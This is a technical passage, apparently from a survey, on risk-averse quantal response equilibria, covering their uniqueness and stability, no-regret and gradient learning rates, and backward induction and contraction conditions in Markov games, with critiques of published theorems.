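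As in any strongly monotone game, the equilibrium moves by at most 1/α times the length of the change in the game map. Only the payoff terms of the map change, and each entry changes by an average of payoff changes, which is at most ‖R − R′‖∞. The map has A_1 + A_2 entries for the players and as many for the adversaries, so the length of the change is at most √(2(A_1 + A_2))‖R − R′‖∞. The factor √(2(A_1 + A_2)) replaces 2(√A_1 + √A_2) in the bound. It is smaller, and half as large when both players have the same number of actions.

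For example, in the meeting game with c = 1, entropic risk, log-barrier noise and ε = τ = 1, α = 3 − √2 ≈ 1.59 for changes in strategy that keep the probabilities summing to 1. If every payoff from going to A falls by a small amount δ and every payoff from going to B rises by δ, the published bound limits the equilibrium's movement to 3.6δ, and the smaller factor reduces this limit to 1.8δ. The equilibrium actually moves by about 0.57δ, as each player's probability of going to A falls by 0.29δ.

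Nash equilibrium has no such bound. *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* gives the example of a coordination game that pays 1 for meeting at one place and *a* for meeting at the other. A rule that selects the better meeting place switches both players as *a* passes 1, so an arbitrarily small error in estimating *a* can change where they meet. This is a serious problem for learning systems that estimate payoffs from data and recompute the equilibrium after each estimate.

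Uniqueness alone doesn't remove the problem, because α shrinks towards zero near the threshold. If the noise in the meeting game falls to ε = 0.13 while τ and c stay at 1, then ετ is just above 1/8 and the equilibrium is still unique. But changing the payoffs by δ = 0.001 moves each player's probability of going to A by nearly 0.05, compared with 0.0003 when ε = 1.

The bound is also unavailable for some pairings, such as reverse KL with negative entropy. Zhang and Mazumdar note in 2026 that this pairing gives strict but not strong monotonicity, because the adversary's curvature vanishes when the real opponent almost never plays some action. The equilibrium is still unique, but no single α works for all payoffs.

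### More than two players

The n-player learning theorem assumes that the penalty is jointly convex, but with three or more players, the KL divergence from a joint distribution to a product of strategies isn't. The monotonicity test avoids this problem because it uses the adversary's own curvature and the cross-derivatives, but not the penalty's curvature in the opponents' strategies.

Take entropic risk and log-barrier noise, and let adversary i choose a joint distribution p_i over the opponents' actions. Let r_j(b) be the change in the probability of player j's action b, divided by that probability. With equal weights, the payoffs cancel as before. Minimising over adversary i's changes leaves a contribution of

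−(1/(4τ_i)) Var(Σ_{j≠i} r_j(a_j)),

where the joint action a is drawn from p_i. The variance of a sum of n − 1 terms is at most n − 1 times the sum of their variances, however correlated they are. The variance of r_j is in turn at most Σ_b r_j(b)². The noise term of player j contributes ε_jΣ_b r_j(b)², so the whole test is positive if every player j satisfies

ε_j > ((n − 1)/4) Σ_{i≠j} 1/τ_i.

The sharper bound on the variance from the two-player case halves the right-hand side, replacing (n − 1)/4 with (n − 1)/8. Identical players then have a unique RQE when

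ετ > (n − 1)²/8.

The repaired version of the learning theorem requires ετ ≥ (n − 1)², so the two thresholds differ by a factor of 8 for any number of players.

The condition contains a square because players fear that their opponents will act together. Suppose n players choose between A and B. Each player loses a large amount H whenever all the others choose the same action, and gains c for choosing it too. When H is large enough, each player imagines that the others almost always choose the same action. If every opponent then becomes slightly more likely to choose A, the imagined probability that they all choose A rises n − 1 times as fast as it would with a single opponent. With c = (n − 1)/τ and a large enough H, this game has several equilibria whenever ετ is below (n − 1)²/8. This threshold is 1/2 for three players and 12.5 for eleven.

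### What uniqueness buys and what it costs

A unique equilibrium gives a definite prediction from the payoffs and the players' parameters, with no need for a theory of which equilibrium they will choose. It also helps with the reverse problem of inferring payoffs from observed play. *Inverse Matrix Games with Unique Quantal Response Equilibrium* (2022) studies that problem for players who are noisy but not risk-averse. It secures uniqueness through Rosen's condition by restricting the payoffs that the method may consider. With enough risk aversion towards opponents' play, and a suitable pairing of penalty and regulariser, no restriction on payoffs is necessary. (Different payoffs can still produce the same equilibrium, so the observed play doesn't identify them.)

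However, the unique equilibrium may be a bad one. In the meeting game with c = 1, ε = 0.1 and τ = 1, the players can settle at an equilibrium where each goes to A 80% of the time, so they meet 68% of the time. If τ rises to 1.3, the only equilibrium is the one where each flips a fair coin, and they meet half the time. The players are no noisier than before, but they are more cautious, and the extra caution guards each of them against a partner who is in fact trying to meet them.

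Risk aversion can make a game lose its unique equilibrium. *Learning of Nash Equilibria in Risk-Averse Games* (2024) studies players who are averse to randomness in their costs and choose without noise. In one of its examples, the risk-neutral game is strongly monotone and has a unique equilibrium. With risk aversion, player i's gradient becomes 2ax_i + 2ax_−i − ab, where a and b are constants. Both gradients are then zero whenever x_1 + x_2 = b/2, so the game has infinitely many equilibria.

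*Risk-Averse Bayesian Games with an Unknown Type Distribution* (2026) finds a similar effect in a pricing game. Its condition for uniqueness limits how strongly rivals' prices influence a firm. Entropic risk aversion multiplies that influence by 1 plus the product of the firm's risk aversion, its steepest marginal loss and its largest possible profit margin. The condition therefore becomes stricter as risk aversion grows, and in the limit it no longer guarantees uniqueness.

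The difference probably comes from what the players fear. In an RQE, each player fears a change in the opponents' play, and very risk-averse players prepare for the worst case whatever their opponents do, so their choices depend less on each other. The pricing firms still respond to their rivals' prices, and risk aversion makes that response matter more.

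## Learning algorithms: averages, last iterates and rates

A unique equilibrium is useful to players only if they have a procedure that reaches it. In socially convex games, the average of no-regret play approaches equilibrium, but the players' current strategies, known as the last iterate, may keep changing. Whether they converge depends on the game and the update rule.

### Gradient play

In projected gradient play, every player uses gradient descent with the same step size η. If F is the game map and Π the projection onto the nearest allowed strategies, the whole profile follows

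x^(t+1) = Π[x^t − ηF(x^t)].

This can fail even in matching pennies. Let m be twice a player's probability of heads minus 1, so that a fair coin has m = 0. With stakes of 1, the players' costs are −m_1m_2 and m_1m_2, and one step replaces m_1 by m_1 + ηm_2 and m_2 by m_2 − ηm_1. Each step therefore multiplies the squared distance from equilibrium, m_1² + m_2², by 1 + η². If the players start at distance 0.1 with η = 0.1, their strategies spiral outwards and reach distance 1 after about 460 steps. Smaller steps slow the spiral but don't stop it. Flokas and colleagues cite work showing that follow-the-regularised-leader methods in zero-sum games circle the equilibrium in continuous time but drift away from it in discrete steps.

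Adding curvature to the players' costs stops the spiral. If each player's cost also includes εm_i²/2, the factor becomes (1 − ηε)² + η², which is below 1 whenever η < 2ε/(1 + ε²). With ε = 0.5 and η = 0.1, the distance falls by about 4.5% per step, or by a factor of 100 in about 100 steps.

The same thing happens in every strongly monotone game with constant α whose game map is L-Lipschitz, meaning that ‖F(x) − F(y)‖ ≤ L‖x − y‖. The equilibrium satisfies x* = Π[x* − ηF(x*)], and projecting two points never moves them further apart, so

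‖x^(t+1) − x*‖² ≤ (1 − 2ηα + η²L²)‖x^t − x*‖².

With η = α/L² the factor is 1 − α²/L², so the error shrinks exponentially. (The optimisation literature calls this linear convergence.)

### Mirror descent

Mirror descent replaces straight-line distance with a measure suited to the strategy set. Given a strictly convex function ψ, let B(x; y) be the height of ψ at x above its tangent at y. The update is

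x^(t+1) = argmin over x of ηF(x^t)ᵀx + B(x; x^t).

Setting ψ = ½‖x‖² gives gradient play. Setting ψ to negative entropy gives multiplicative weights, in which a player multiplies the probability of each action j by exp(ηu_j), where u_j is the action's expected payoff, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. In matching pennies, the players' strategies don't converge under either method.

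Sokota and colleagues add noise to this update and call the result magnetic mirror descent. The regulariser enters the minimisation directly:

x^(t+1) = argmin over x of η[F(x^t)ᵀx + εψ(x)] + B(x; x^t),

where F now contains only the payoffs. With negative entropy, the new probability of action j is proportional to [π_j exp(ηu_j)]^(1/(1+ηε)). The exponent is below 1, which pulls the strategy towards uniform play. In a zero-sum game with η ≤ ε/L², the divergence from the logit QRE falls by at least the factor 1 + ηε at every step. The method never evaluates the gradient of the entropy, which is infinite at the edge of the strategy set.

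The theorem extends to any game whose map is monotone before the noise is added. Risk aversion violates this condition because the adversary's penalty depends on the opponent's strategy, and only noise offsets that dependence. To apply the theorem to an RQE, one would have to keep part of the noise in F.

### Extragradient and optimistic gradient

The extragradient method takes a trial step and then uses the gradient found there to make the real one:

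x^(t+½) = Π[x^t − ηF(x^t)], x^(t+1) = Π[x^t − ηF(x^(t+½))].

In matching pennies, this multiplies the squared distance to equilibrium by 1 − η² + η⁴ at each step, so for η < 1 the players spiral inwards without any added curvature. However, they need a gradient at a profile they haven't played. They could get it by playing the trial profile in alternate rounds, but Golowich, Pattathil and Daskalakis (2020), in *Tight last-iterate convergence rates for no-regret learning in multi-player games*, show that a hostile opponent can then make regret grow in proportion to the number of rounds, T.

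The optimistic gradient method avoids the trial step by reusing the previous gradient. Without constraints, the update is

x^(t+1) = x^t − 2ηF(x^t) + ηF(x^(t−1)).

If gradients change slowly, 2F(x^t) − F(x^(t−1)) is a good guess at the next one. Each round needs only one gradient. With shrinking step sizes, the regret against any opponent grows no faster than √T.

The step size still has to suit the game. *Adaptive Learning in Continuous Games* (Hsieh, Antonakopoulos and Mertikopoulos, 2021) considers two players who choose θ and φ between −4 and 8, with costs θφ and −θφ. The method converges to the equilibrium (0, 0) if the step size η is below 1/√3 ≈ 0.58. At η = 0.7, play never settles there, and its average converges to a point that isn't an equilibrium, so a player who watched only the average would not notice the failure. The paper solves this by setting each player's step size from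 the gradients that player has seen. The resulting methods keep regret below order √T against any opponents, and they converge in every smooth monotone game when all players use them.

### Rates

Golowich and colleagues prove that in smooth monotone games without constraints, the last iterate of the optimistic gradient method has an error of order 1/√T. They also prove that no method that combines a fixed number of past strategies and gradients with fixed coefficients can achieve a faster rate. The constants are very large. With L = 1, the theorem allows steps of at most 1/150 and guarantees a gradient below 1% of the starting distance only after about 8 × 10¹¹ rounds. They did not try to optimise these constants, so the bound is a poor guide to speed in practice.

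Cai and Zheng (2023), in *Doubly Optimal No-Regret Learning in Monotone Games*, reach a rate of order 1/T, the best possible for methods that use only gradients. Their accelerated method adds (x^1 − x^t)/(t + 1) inside both projections of the constrained optimistic method. This term pulls towards the starting strategy and works like a regulariser whose weight shrinks to zero, so it supplies curvature early on without changing the final answer. The √T regret bound requires shrinking steps, whereas the 1/T rate requires constant steps. An adaptive version chooses between them by tracking how much the player's own gradients vary.

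The table gives the order of the error after T rounds, where the error is what players could gain by deviating. The rates hold for smooth costs and suitable step sizes.

| Method | Regret against any opponents | Average, socially convex games | Last iterate, monotone games | Last iterate, strongly monotone games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projected gradient | √T | 1/√T | May cycle or diverge | Exponential |
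| Extragradient | Up to T | 1/T | 1/√T | Exponential |
| Optimistic gradient | √T | 1/T | 1/√T | Exponential |
| Accelerated optimistic gradient | √T | (log T)/T | 1/T | 1/T |

Smooth socially convex games are monotone only after weighting the players, so the last-iterate results apply to them if each player's step size is proportional to that player's weight. Players with different noise or risk aversion may therefore have to coordinate their step sizes. The averaging theorem does not require step sizes to be proportional to the weights.

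*Adaptive, Doubly Optimal No-Regret Learning in Strongly Monotone and Exp-Concave Games* (2023) gives an adaptive form of gradient descent that has optimal regret for a player who uses it alone and reaches equilibrium when everyone uses it. *Linear Last-Iterate Convergence Rates for Optimistic Learning in Harmonic Games* (2026) shows that optimistic learning converges exponentially fast in games such as matching pennies, where the gains from all single-player deviations from any action profile sum to zero. This rate doesn't depend on noise to supply curvature.

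### True and linearised regret

Gradient methods control a stricter quantity than regret. Player i's linearised regret is

LR_i(T) = max over x_i of Σ_t ∇_if_i(x^t)ᵀ(x^t_i − x_i).

Linearised regret is regret computed with each round's cost replaced by its tangent at the strategy the player chose. A convex cost never falls below its tangents, so true regret is never larger than linearised regret.

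Vanishing linearised regret is enough for average convergence in every monotone game. For any profile x,

Σ_i LR_i(T) ≥ Σ_t F(x^t)ᵀ(x^t − x) ≥ Σ_t F(x)ᵀ(x^t − x) = T·F(x)ᵀ(x̄ − x).

The first step compares every player with the same x, and the second uses monotonicity. Dividing by T shows that any limit of the averages satisfies F(x)ᵀ(x − x̄) ≥ 0 for all x, and is therefore an equilibrium in a monotone game. If Σ_i LR_i(T)/T = δ is small, players can gain at most 2D√(Lδ) by deviating from x̄, where D is the diameter of the set of profiles. Because of the square root, averages may converge more slowly than in socially convex games.

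In a strongly monotone game, setting x = x* in the same argument gives

(1/T) Σ_t ‖x^t − x*‖² ≤ Σ_i LR_i(T)/(αT).

The players are then close to equilibrium in almost every round, as well as on average.

Vanishing true regret guarantees less than vanishing linearised regret. In the earlier game with costs x_i²/2 − 0.75x_1x_2, the players had no true regret when they both chose 1 in four rounds out of five and 0 in the fifth, although their average was not an equilibrium. Their linearised regret is 0.4 per round, so no gradient method with vanishing linearised regret could repeat this pattern indefinitely.

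For true regret, the known convergence results require the game to have more structure. Social convexity makes the players' average strategies converge. Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues point out that any no-regret learners approach equilibrium in a zero-sum game where each player's cost is strongly convex in their own strategy (*On the Convergence of No-Regret Learning Dynamics in Time-Varying Games*, 2023).

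### Whether any no-regret method finds an RQE

Mazumdar and colleagues write that "arbitrary no-regret learning algorithms" can compute an RQE. This is correct under their condition on noise and risk aversion, provided that regret is measured with the risk-averse costs f_i, not ordinary payoffs.

When the condition holds with room to spare, a stronger statement is true. Take two identical players with ετ > 1 and either of the paper's two pairings of penalty and regulariser, and let

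G(π) = f_1(π) + f_2(π) − f_1(π*_1, π_2) − f_2(π_1, π*_2),

where π* is the RQE. The average of G over the rounds is at most the sum of the players' average regrets, r_1 + r_2. The first two terms add up to a convex function plus (ε − 1/τ)(ν_1 + ν_2), and the two subtracted costs are concave in the variables that remain, so G is strongly convex with constant ε − 1/τ. It is zero at π*, where its gradient is the game map, so it cannot fall in any allowed direction. Therefore

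(1/T) Σ_t ‖π^t − π*‖² ≤ 2(r_1 + r_2)/(ε − 1/τ).

So every no-regret method, however strange, keeps these players near the RQE in almost every round.

Below the learning condition, the claim can fail even when the RQE is unique. One example is the meeting game with c = 1.26, entropic risk, log-barrier noise, ε = 0.2 and τ = 1. Since ετ is above 1/8, the only RQE is for both players to toss fair coins. Suppose that in four rounds out of five both go to A with probability 0.7, and in the fifth both toss fair coins. Each player's average cost is then −0.030 relative to always tossing fair coins, while the best fixed strategy would give −0.026. Neither player has any regret, yet on average they go to A with probability 0.66 rather than the RQE's 0.5. With stakes c = √(8ε/τ), a pattern of this kind exists whenever ετ < 1/2. The threshold in the learning condition ετ ≥ 1 might therefore be lowered,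 but not below 1/2 if the condition is to cover every no-regret method.

Gradient play does better when ετ is above 1/8, because the game between identical players is then strongly monotone once we exclude strategies near the boundary, and remains so after we solve for the adversaries' choices. With small enough steps, gradient play therefore converges exponentially. In the example, players who start at probability 0.7 and take steps of 0.5 in their leans come within 0.002 of a fair coin after about 50 steps. For identical players with ετ between 1/8 and 1, the choice of algorithm therefore matters, and gradient play is a safe choice.

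### Gradients at the boundary

The log-barrier's gradient, −ε/π_j, is unbounded as π_j approaches zero, so standard regret bounds don't apply directly. The adversary's gradient is also unbounded, but it grows only logarithmically because the KL penalty contributes a log(p_j/π_j) term. Hsieh and colleagues note that mirror descent with decreasing step sizes can have regret that grows faster than T when the divergence B is unbounded, as it is for multiplicative weights.

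Best replies never come near the boundary, so players can avoid it too. Suppose a player has A actions and payoffs that span a range B. The log-barrier response is π_j = ε/(μ − u_j), where u_j is now the expected payoff under the adversary's distribution. The most likely action has probability at least 1/A, and it is the one with the highest payoff, so μ − max_k u_k ≤ Aε. No other action's payoff is more than B lower. Hence μ − u_j ≤ Aε + B, and

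π_j ≥ ε/(Aε + B).

The same bound holds for the best fixed strategy in hindsight, because averaging over rounds keeps the expected payoffs within the same range. Players can therefore use only strategies above this floor without changing their equilibria or their regret. On this smaller set, each entry of the log-barrier's gradient is at most Aε + B. A KL adversary can use a floor lower by the factor exp(−τB), which keeps the logarithms finite.

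In any two-player game with two actions each and payoffs between 0 and 1, players with ε = τ = 1 have a floor of 1/3. Their gradients along the strategy set have length at most 2.5/√2, and their costs have curvature at least 4. Gradient descent on f_i with steps 1/(4t) therefore has regret at most 0.39(1 + log T). After about 580 rounds, neither player can lower their cost by more than 0.01 by deviating from the average profile.

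Mazumdar and colleagues ran projected gradient descent on the four-player game for T = 10,000 steps, with step sizes η between 0.0001 and 0.001. The resulting strategies varied by about 2% over some 20 runs. The standard regret bound includes a term D²/(2ηT), where D is the distance a player's strategy may have to move. With D² = 2, this term alone is between 0.1 and 1 for these step sizes. The runs therefore agreed more closely than the general theory guarantees, probably because of the curvature of the noise terms.

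### What each player has to observe

Players need to know their opponents' current mixed strategies as well as their own payoffs, whether they simulate their own adversaries or use the closed form of f_i. This is a strong requirement, because in most real games players see only actions. Under the KL penalty, substituting the latest action for the mixed strategy removes the risk aversion. The observed action has probability 1, so the adversary can't move probability to any other action, and f_i becomes an ordinary noisy cost. The player would then be learning as if for a QRE, without the guarantee that risk aversion provides. Players could instead estimate their opponents' strategies from recent actions, but only if those strategies change slowly enough for the estimates to stay accurate.

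This is less of a problem in a laboratory or a simulation, where one program can hold every strategy. Even then, the adversary's distribution has an entry for each combination of the opponents' actions, so its size grows exponentially with the number of players.

### Learning from noisy payoffs

Work on a related equilibrium requires less information. In *Generalized Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Shukla, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025), each player adds a regulariser based on a general divergence, such as Wasserstein or Rényi, to their expected payoff. The resulting equilibrium exists because it is a Nash equilibrium of a perturbed game. It also solves a variational inequality, which makes a proposed solution easy to check.

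Their learning rule is a smoothed form of the Frank–Wolfe method, which finds the pure strategy that looks best under the current gradient and moves part of the way towards it. Players estimate their gradients from repeated simulations of the game, so the estimates are noisy, and their errors may be correlated. In experiments on games with up to 1,000 actions, their rule needed fewer iterations than the algorithms it was compared with. The version published in 2026, *Efficient Decentralized Learning of Generalized Quantal Response Equilibrium* by Zhao, Shukla and colleagues, adds a projection step and uses bandit feedback, meaning players learn only from the payoffs of the actions they try.

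Both papers prove convergence under assumptions that make the equilibrium unique. These assumptions are a serious restriction, because the general class includes logit QRE at low noise, which is PPAD-hard to compute. The 2025 paper describes its equilibrium as "more amenable to computation than QRE", which can therefore be true only for games that meet the assumptions. Unlike the condition for RQE, these assumptions don't provide a threshold on the players' characteristics that applies to all payoffs.

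*Learning of Nash Equilibria in Risk-Averse Games* has a similar limitation. Its players choose from continuous sets, face random costs, and minimise conditional value-at-risk over the worst share q of cases. In each round, a player draws a new sample of the randomness and re-evaluates all past samples at the current profile. The player then estimates the cost cutoff for the worst cases, averages the gradients of the samples above it, and takes a projected gradient step. To do this, players must see everyone's past actions and know the form of their own cost.

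With high probability, the average squared distance from equilibrium falls at a rate of about 1/√T. The bound contains a term proportional to 1/q², so a player who worries about the worst 5% of cases (q = 0.05) contributes 400 times as much as a risk-neutral player (q = 1). The work per round also grows, because the algorithm revisits every earlier sample in each round.

The proof assumes that each cost is the sum of a random part that depends only on the player's own choice and a deterministic part that depends on everyone's choices, and that the deterministic part is strongly monotone. Because the risk measure is translation invariant, it leaves the deterministic part unchanged. Risk aversion adds only a convex function of the player's own choice, so at every q it preserves the strong monotonicity that gives convergence. The assumption rules out the paper's example with infinitely many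 equilibria, in which the randomness multiplies both players' choices.

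## Games played over many stages

The games so far have been played once, with a fixed table of payoffs. But drivers, robots and trading programs act repeatedly, and their actions change the situation they face next. Markov games model these interactions. Lloyd Shapley introduced them in 1953 as stochastic games.

A Markov game has S states. At each step, the players see the current state s and choose actions simultaneously. Player i then receives a reward R_i(s, a), where a is the joint action, and the game moves to state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). A policy gives each player a mixed strategy for every state. If the game lasts a fixed number of steps H, the strategy may also depend on the step. A policy that does not depend on the step is called stationary.

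### Why the conditions must not depend on payoffs

If we know how everyone will play from the next step on, each state is a one-shot game in which the total payoff of a joint action is its immediate payoff plus the value of what follows. The description of the Markov game doesn't contain these total payoffs, because they depend on the equilibria at later steps. They can also form any table. If all immediate payoffs in the first step are zero and each joint action leads to a different state, the total payoffs in the first game are the values of those states.

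A uniqueness condition on noise alone can therefore hold at one step and fail at the step before. Suppose two people play the meeting game with stakes c = 1 for up to H rounds, and the game ends the first time they miss each other. Both have logit noise ε = 0.6 and no risk aversion. In the last round, c ≤ 2ε = 1.2, so the only quantal response equilibrium (QRE) is for both to toss fair coins, and each expects to earn 1/2. In the round before, meeting is worth 1 now plus an expected 1/2 from the last round. The stakes are therefore 1.5, which is more than 1.2, so this round has three equilibria.

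More generally, if each of H steps gives a payoff between 0 and 1, the one-shot payoffs can span a range of up to H. The logit noise needed to guarantee a unique QRE between two players then rises from 1/2 to H/2. The conditions for a risk-averse quantal response equilibrium (RQE) don't depend on the payoffs, so they stay the same. If the two people also have reverse KL penalties with τ = 2, then ετ = 1.2, and tossing fair coins is the only equilibrium in every round.

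### Backward induction

Mazumdar and colleagues solve games with a fixed number of steps from the end. In the last step there is no future, so every state is an ordinary one-shot game with payoffs R_i(s, a). The algorithm computes an RQE for each state and records player i's value V_i(s), which is minus the player's risk-averse cost. For the step before, it builds the payoffs

Q_i(s, a) = R_i(s, a) + inf over P̃ of [Σ_s′ P̃(s′)V_i(s′) + D_env(P̃, P(·|s, a))],

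computes an RQE of this game in every state, and continues back to the first step. The infimum adds a second imagined adversary, who tampers with the transitions instead of the opponents' play and pays the penalty D_env for doing so. (The paper defines V_i as a cost but adds it to the payoffs. The formula here has the sign that Zhang and Mazumdar use.)

The computation requires solving for S × H one-shot equilibria. Each is learnable under the one-shot condition on noise and risk aversion, so the theorem requires no assumptions about the payoffs or the transitions.

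Small errors add up over the steps, but they don't multiply. Suppose no player can gain more than e by deviating in any of the one-shot games. Raising all future values by g raises a player's current value by at most g, so a player who deviates from some step onwards can gain at most e more than they could by deviating from the next step onwards. Over H steps, the gain is at most H × e.

This argument includes a player's future noise terms in the future values. Mazumdar and colleagues' definition of the equilibrium leaves those terms out, but their algorithm appears to include them. Without them, a player might gain by planning to be less noisy later. The definition doesn't rule this out because it considers deviations at only one step.

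Including noise costs can give an extra round negative value when the length of the game depends on how people play. With log-barrier noise and ε = 1, tossing a fair coin has a noise cost of 2 log 2 ≈ 1.39. A further round of the meeting game, worth 1/2, would then count as −0.89, and meeting in the round before would be worth only 0.11. Subtracting a constant from the regulariser so that uniform play has zero noise cost solves this problem. The constant makes no difference in a one-shot game.

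If every one-shot game has a unique RQE, so does the game played over many steps. Play in the last step doesn't depend on what happened earlier. This determines the payoffs in the step before, so play there is also unique, and so on back to the first step. Players therefore can't support cooperation by threatening to switch to a worse equilibrium later, because there is no other equilibrium.

### Two agents near a cliff

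Mazumdar and colleagues tried the algorithm on a 6 × 6 grid in which two agents walk to separate goals. The reward is 1 for reaching a goal, −2 for falling off a cliff, and 0 for an ordinary step. An agent moves in the direction it chose with probability 0.9 and otherwise slips. This probability falls to 0.5 when the agents are within one cell of each other, which makes it risky for them to be close. The agents have log-barrier noise and KL penalties on both the other agent's play and the transitions. An episode lasts 200 steps and there are 36² = 1,296 pairs of positions, so backward induction solves about 259,000 one-shot games.

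The paper shows the agents' paths for two settings of ε and τ, both of which satisfy the learning condition. In the more cautious setting, the first agent takes a long route round the cliff. The second keeps out of the first one's way and never reaches its goal. In the other, both take riskier paths and reach their goals, and the first waits in a corner until the second has passed.

The experiment shows that the algorithm can handle a problem of this size and that its parameters change behaviour in the expected direction, but it is weak evidence for anything more. The paper gives no average payoffs or numbers of falls for these agents, and it doesn't compare them with QRE or Nash players. A single τ sets an agent's caution about both slipping and the other agent, so one can't tell which causes the detours.

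In a second version, the transition penalty is the ℓ₁ distance, and the agents are less cautious about the cliff in one direction. But that version also has a different loss for falling (100), prize (20) and length (100 steps), so the ℓ₁ penalty may not be why the agents are less cautious.

### Estimating the transitions from samples

If the transition probabilities P are unknown, the players can estimate them from a simulator that draws N next states for every state, joint action and step. The algorithm then uses the observed frequencies P̂ in place of P. Mazumdar and colleagues assume that this substitution changes the penalty D_env(P̃, P) by at most L‖P − P̂‖₁.

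The error in the values at one step is then at most the error at the next step plus L‖P − P̂‖₁. Over H steps it is at most HL times the largest estimation error. With probability 1 − q, that estimation error is at most √(14S log(2SH·ΠA_i/q)/N), where ΠA_i is the number of joint actions. Comparing the computed policy with a deviation uses this bound twice. So no player can gain more than δ by deviating at any one step if

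N ≥ 64H²L²S log(2SH·ΠA_i/q)/δ².

This is the version that the proof establishes. The printed theorem has N on both sides of its inequality and uses the same symbol for both the error and the failure probability.

The bound is far too large to be useful in practice. For the grid with the cliff, with four moves per agent, L = 1 and q = 0.05, it gives about 6 × 10¹⁰ samples for every state, step and pair of moves, even for an error of 1, which is as large as the reward for reaching the goal. The bound allows for moves that could lead to any state, but a move on the grid can lead to only a few.

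The constant L also hides a cost. Mazumdar and colleagues give L = 1 as the value for penalties such as the ℓ₁ distance. With the penalty L‖P̃ − P‖₁, the adversary can shift probability from any next state to the worst state in the game, at a price of 2L per unit. It does so whenever the gap in value exceeds 2L. The player therefore values the future at

Σ_s′ P(s′) min(V_i(s′), V_min + 2L),

where V_min is the lowest value of any state, including states the player can't reach from here. With L = 1, a next state 50 above the worst one is worth no more than a next state 2 above it. Players who are close to risk-neutral about transitions need L to be about half the range of values, which can be H/2. The number of samples then grows like H⁴ instead of H².

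The total also grows exponentially with the number of players, because the simulator must run every joint action. With four actions each, two players have 16 joint actions and ten players have about a million. Backward induction has the same problem even when the transitions are known, since its payoff tables have an entry for every joint action. The preprint of *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* cites two 2023 papers with methods whose sample counts grow only polynomially with the number of players, but these methods are designed to find correlated equilibria.

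### Games without a last step

In many models the game goes on forever and players discount the future, so a payoff t steps ahead counts γ^t times as much as one now, where γ < 1. A stationary policy is desirable here because it is simple to store and follow. Backward induction cannot be used to find one because there is no last stage to start from, and the values and strategies depend on each other.

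This circularity makes even weak equilibria hard to find. Constantinos Daskalakis, Noah Golowich and Kaiqing Zhang proved in 2022 that computing a stationary coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE) is PPAD-hard, although a CCE of a one-shot game is easy to compute. Their result holds even for two players who take turns. Only one player moves in each state, so they gain nothing from correlating their actions within a state.

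Players who accept a nonstationary policy can avoid the problem by stopping the calculation after T steps. If each step's payoff is between 0 and 1, the discounted payoffs after step T total at most γ^T/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9, backward induction over 66 steps gives a policy from which no player can gain more than 0.01 by deviating. This works for both CCE and RQE, but RQE doesn't require the players to share a signal.

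Zhang and Mazumdar look for stationary RQE in two-player games. They assume that the four-player game with the imagined adversaries is strongly monotone with constant α, so that every one-shot game has a unique RQE. Let C_i(R) be player i's cost in that equilibrium when the payoffs are R. Their operator T takes a guess Q at the payoffs in every state and returns a new one:

(TQ)_i(s, a) = R_i(s, a) + γ inf over P̃ of [−Σ_s′ P̃(s′)C_i(Q(s′)) + D_env(P̃, P(·|s, a))].

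If Q is a fixed point of T, the RQE of its one-shot games form a stationary RQE of the whole game. With bounded noise terms, a fixed point exists for every γ < 1 by Brouwer's theorem, because T is continuous and maps a bounded set of guesses into itself. Finding one is harder. If T is a contraction, meaning that it reduces the distance between any two guesses by at least a fixed factor, the fixed point is unique and applying T repeatedly converges to it.

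We can see when T is a contraction by comparing the payoffs R and R′ in one state, with equilibria π and π′. The largest difference between R and R′ in any entry is δ, and the penalty D_i includes the weight 1/τ_i.

1. Playing π′_i against π_−i can't cost player i less than playing π_i, so C_i(R) is at most the cost of (π′_i, π_−i) under R.
2. That cost exceeds C_i(R′) by at most δ, for the change in payoffs, plus the change in D_i when the opponent's strategy moves from π′_−i to π_−i. The noise terms cancel because player i uses π′_i in both cases.
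3. If D_i is L-Lipschitz in the opponent's strategy, the second part is at most L‖π_−i − π′_−i‖.
4. By the stability result for one-shot RQE, the strategies move by at most 2(√A_1 + √A_2)δ/α.

Swapping R and R′ gives the same bound in the other direction. The costs therefore change by at most δ(1 + 2L(√A_1 + √A_2)/α). The infimum over P̃ doesn't enlarge this, so T is a contraction if

γ < α/(α + 2L(√A_1 + √A_2)).

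(Zhang and Mazumdar also allow equality, but T might then preserve distances instead of reducing them.)

### Whether the assumptions are compatible

The published theorem requires more of the penalty than this derivation does. It requires D_i to be a metric, and therefore to obey the triangle inequality. It also requires strong monotonicity, which makes D_i strongly convex in its first argument. No penalty can satisfy both requirements.

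Take two different distributions p and q with midpoint m. A metric is zero when its two arguments are equal, so strong convexity gives

D(m, q) ≤ ½D(p, q) − (α/8)‖p − q‖²,

and the same bound for D(m, p). Adding the two and using the symmetry of a metric,

D(p, m) + D(m, q) ≤ D(p, q) − (α/4)‖p − q‖².

The route through m is then shorter than the direct distance, which violates the triangle inequality, so the theorem as stated applies to no games.

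The published proof is easy to repair because it uses the triangle inequality only to bound the change in D_i when the opponent's strategy changes. Lipschitz continuity in the second argument also gives that bound, as in step 3. The penalty ½‖p − π‖²/τ has this property, with L = √2/τ, and is strongly convex in p. The KL divergence is not Lipschitz in its second argument because it can be infinite.

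Even so, the repaired bound allows very little patience. The constant α can't exceed the adversary's own curvature, which is 1/τ for the squared penalty. With two actions each, γ must then be below

(1/τ)/(1/τ + 2(√2/τ)(2√2)) = 1/9,

however noisy or risk-averse the players are. At γ = 1/9, the whole future is worth at most an eighth of the largest payoff in a single step. The abstract's promise of convergence in all discounted two-player games holds only for players this impatient. The smaller constant √(2(A_1 + A_2)) in the stability result raises the limit to 1/5.

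The limit is low because one constant α covers both the players and their adversaries. More noise holds the players' strategies still, but α stays at or below 1/τ because of the adversaries. Treating them separately gives a much better result. Take two actions each, the squared penalty, entropy noise and identical players. Let t be the change in one player's probability of the first action when the payoffs change by up to δ, and s the change in the opposing adversary's guess at that probability. The payoffs cancel in the monotonicity test as before, leaving

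4εt² + (2/τ)(s² − st) ≤ 2δ(|s| + |t|)

when summed over the two pairs of player and adversary. Solving for the largest possible t gives

|t| ≤ τδ(3 + 4√(1 + ετ))/(8ετ − 1).

The penalty changes by at most 2|t|/τ, so T is a contraction if

γ < (8ετ − 1)/(8ετ + 5 + 8√(1 + ετ)).

| ετ | T is a contraction for γ below |
|---|---|
| 1/8 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 0.71 |
| 100 | 0.90 |
| 10,000 | 0.99 |

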